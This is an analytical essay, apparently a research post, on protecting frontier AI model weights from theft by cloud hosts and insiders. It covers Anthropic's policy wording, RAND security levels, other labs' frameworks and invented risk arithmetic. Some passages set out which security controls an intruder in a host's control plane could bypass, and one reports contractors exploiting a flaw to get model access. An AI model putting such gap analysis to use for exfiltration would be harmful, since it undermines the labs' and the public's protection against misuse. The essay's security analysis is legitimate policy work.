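Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic had to be "highly protected" against most attackers who might try to steal the weights, including corporate espionage teams. The policy excluded both state programmes that specifically target Anthropic and about ten other groups with state-level resources.

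A footnote also excluded "sophisticated insiders", meaning insiders who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. Anthropic introduced this wording on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. The earlier wording explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to Anthropic (2026), which describes the change as minor.

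If a host's employees count as insiders, Anthropic's policy didn't promise to stop those with access to the relevant servers. Otherwise, the attackers it promised to resist included an espionage team from Amazon or Google.

Clinton replied that Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment without exception, but that he couldn't discuss specific partnerships. Habryka asked whether this meant that no host could extract the weights, even with its own executives' support. According to Habryka, Clinton answered briefly that the May update had dealt with the concern. Karnofsky also said that the threat was out of scope. So Anthropic's main defence was that it had never promised to stop this kind of theft, and it didn't publicly claim that its hosts couldn't commit it.

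Karnofsky read "insiders" more broadly, and said that his view of the threats influenced his reading. He found some support in the US cybersecurity agency CISA's definition, which treats anyone with authorised access as a potential insider, whoever employs them. He argued that such people are hard to defend against for similar reasons, and that companies have their own interest in keeping the group small and vetted. At the time he was mainly concerned about terrorists and other small groups, and he didn't think theft by a host added much to that risk.

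Habryka replied that everyone he had asked outside Anthropic took "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff. He estimated that the broad reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people instead of 50 to 100. Karnofsky then said he had meant people with authorised access to the weights themselves, and he didn't think thousands of people at partner companies had that access. He wasn't sure why the footnote referred to access to systems instead.

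Habryka's original objection applied again after this clarification. On Karnofsky's reading, a data-centre executive who can reach the servers but has no permission to handle the weights isn't a sophisticated insider, so the policy would promise protection against theft by that executive. Karnofsky guessed that such people would find it quite difficult to take the weights, but he wasn't confident. He said he would push for clearer wording in the next version.

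The wording of the policy favours Habryka. The footnote explains the words "internal employees", and a separate clause required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the same standard in partners' environments. But whether Anthropic broke its promise also depends on whether a host's espionage team would probably have succeeded, and the evidence on that isn't public.

Another commenter argued that, under either reading, a policy that excludes many people with access from the threats it covers also weakens its promise against criminals. Criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account, and an intruder who hijacked a host engineer's account could do much of what the engineer could do.

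Employees of outside companies sometimes misuse their access. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get an access key that worked for models including Mythos Preview, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). They could access that model for about two weeks. They didn't get model weights, and a labelling contractor has far less access than a data-centre administrator. Still, the incident is a reason not to rely too much on another company's vetting.

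### What Anthropic promises now

Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, in force since February 2026, separates what the company plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the recommendations on its own, because less careful competitors might overtake it.

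Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, keeps the division between the company's own commitments and its recommendations for the industry. The company promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. For models that could replace scarce weapons experts or automate AI research, it recommends that the industry adopt much stronger security, enough to resist well-resourced attackers.

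Both versions add the condition that, if a credible safety regime covered the whole industry, companies under it wouldn't have to treat each other as threats to their weights. Google, Amazon and Microsoft develop models as well as hosting Anthropic's, so such a regime could remove the companies Habryka was worried about from the list of attackers. The condition is reasonable only if the regime could detect a theft by a host, which would be difficult for the same reasons that insider theft is hard to notice.

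Version 3.0 also drops the requirement to document how models in a partner's environment meet the security standard. A senior official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, still has to check major contracts against the policy. Anthropic now lists its detailed security goals in a separate roadmap and describes them as "not hard commitments".

Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* still says that ASL-3 protects against corporate espionage, and still excludes insiders with lasting access to systems that process weights. It doesn't say whether a host's staff count as insiders.

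The report lists ten notable controls, including limits on how fast data can leave sensitive systems, approval by a second employee for access to weights, and hourly logins for powerful cloud accounts. Most of these restrict people who come in through Anthropic's own accounts, devices and networks. They would seriously hinder someone who stole an engineer's password, but would do much less to hinder an intruder in a host's control plane. The control that stops anyone from saving weights in unapproved storage uses the host's own policy software, so it works only if the host runs that software honestly.

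By August, rud.is reports, Anthropic was warning that its risk was growing as it added computing capacity from providers whose security varied in maturity. It also expected theft to become more attractive as it closed other ways to copy its models' abilities. It admitted that it couldn't stop the most capable states and said that no other frontier developer could either.

### RAND's levels and the other labs' frameworks

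The stronger standard that Anthropic recommends is "RAND SL4", a term from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND. The report defines five security levels by the attackers a lab could probably stop:

| Level | Attackers the lab could probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
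| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | The same agencies' top-priority operations |

RAND recommended that labs keep their weights on a small number of closely monitored systems and use confidential computing while a model is running. Both conflict with how labs serve models today, from many data centres and on chips from several makers. RAND thought labs could not reach the fifth security level without help from governments.

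A lab's weights don't meet a RAND security level if one of its hosts falls short of it. A lab that reached SL4 in its own offices but served its model from an SL2 host would have SL2 security overall, because a thief could steal the weights from the host.

Google DeepMind has adopted RAND's vocabulary most directly. Its September 2025 framework recommends a RAND security level for each dangerous capability, rising to SL4 for models that could automate AI research. OpenAI's April 2025 framework requires adequate security controls before it releases a model with "High" capability in an area such as biology. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI promises to halt development until it has worked out which controls would be adequate.

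Meta promised in February 2025 to protect its most dangerous models from theft as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable", which leaves it a lot of discretion. In August 2025, xAI, now SpaceXAI, committed to a standard of preventing theft by a motivated non-state actor. A disloyal employee of a cloud provider would fit that description if no government was involved. Labs revise these commitments often, so some of the wording may have changed.

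These commitments set a goal for the lab's overall security but leave it largely unclear what the lab must require of a host. This ambiguity matters most for OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent most of their computing. Google DeepMind's main host is its parent company, which can give its data-centre staff direct orders.

### The arithmetic of several hosts

Invented numbers show how much a lab can achieve by improving only its own security. Say the yearly chance of a theft through the lab itself is 1%, and that each of three independent hosts adds a 0.5% chance. The weights stay safe only if all four routes hold, so the yearly chance of a theft is:

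1 − (0.99 × 0.995 × 0.995 × 0.995) = 2.48%

| Chance through the lab | Hosts at 0.5% each | Total yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 | 2.48% |
| 0.1% | 3 | 1.59% |
| 0% | 3 | 1.49% |
| 1% | 1 | 1.50% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.60% |

If the lab removes 90% of its own risk, the total falls by only about a third. Even a lab with no risk of its own would face a yearly risk of 1.49%. In this example, dropping two hosts helps slightly more than that 90% reduction, but the lab has to do both to get well below 1%.

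The hosts' failures wouldn't be independent. Several clouds use KVM, Intel or AMD processors, and the same outside identity providers, so one flaw could expose copies at all of them. If each host's own risk stays the same, this overlap lowers the combined chance of theft, because a thief needs only one copy and gains little from a flaw that exposes all three. If the three hosts always failed together, the combined chance would be 0.5%, compared with 1.49% if they failed independently. If a shared flaw accounted for 0.2 percentage points of each host's 0.5%, the combined chance would be about 1.1%.

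The opposite is true if the lab splits its checkpoints so that a thief needs the parts from all three hosts. If the hosts fail independently, the chance of losing all three in a year is 0.005 × 0.005 × 0.005, or one in eight million. With the same shared flaw, the chance is about 0.2%, or one in 500. A lab that splits its weights should therefore choose hosts with different software and hardware, and avoid using one identity provider for all of them.

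### Fewer hosts, dedicated sites and owned data centres

The simplest way to lower the hosts' share of the risk is to use fewer hosts, dropping the least secure first. But one company may not have enough chips, and a lab with a single host can't easily move if that host raises its prices or has a long outage. Anthropic's minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft would also make leaving any of them expensive.

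A lab could instead keep its most dangerous model off most hosts and serve weaker models everywhere. This works only if the models have different weights. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 by invitation only, but according to rud.is, the more widely available Fable 5 has identical weights and stricter filters. Restricting who may use Mythos 5 doesn't reduce the number of places it can be stolen from, because the filters are separate from the weights and a thief who copied Fable 5 from any host would also have Mythos 5.

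Dedicated sites keep other customers' virtual machines away from the lab's and let the lab set stricter rules for the building, such as requiring approval for each technician. But the operator's staff still have physical access, and the sites may belong to young companies with little experience defending against spies.

A lab that owns and runs its data centres no longer inherits risk from a provider's buildings and staff. It can inspect all its management software, watch every log and dismiss anyone it distrusts. It also has the strongest reason to pay for protection, because it would bear most of the loss. But it has to hire its own technicians and administrators, any of whom could be disloyal, and it still depends on the makers of its chips and firmware. Google owned its systems, and its employee Linwei Ding still copied documents from them.

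The lab would also lose the large cloud's defenders. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have security teams that most labs couldn't match quickly. Those teams see attacks on millions of customers, so they may recognise an attack method before anyone uses it on a lab. Chipmakers warn some clouds about flaws before publishing them, as AMD did with DigitalOcean, and a lab with a few new data centres might not get such warnings.

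With these invented numbers, a lab that moved everything from three hosts to its own data centres would benefit as long as the risk they added was below 1.49% a year, which is almost three times the risk of any one host. If the lab had been using only one host, its own data centres would have to be safer than that host, which is much harder for a newcomer.

The move helps only if the lab removes its weights from the hosts. If it kept all three hosts and added its own site with a 0.5% chance of theft, the total chance of theft would rise from 2.48% to 2.97%. Labs that build their own data centres usually do so because they need more computing power, so they have little reason to give up the machines they rent. Even a lab that trained its models entirely in its own buildings would have copies at Amazon, Google or Microsoft if those clouds served the models to customers.
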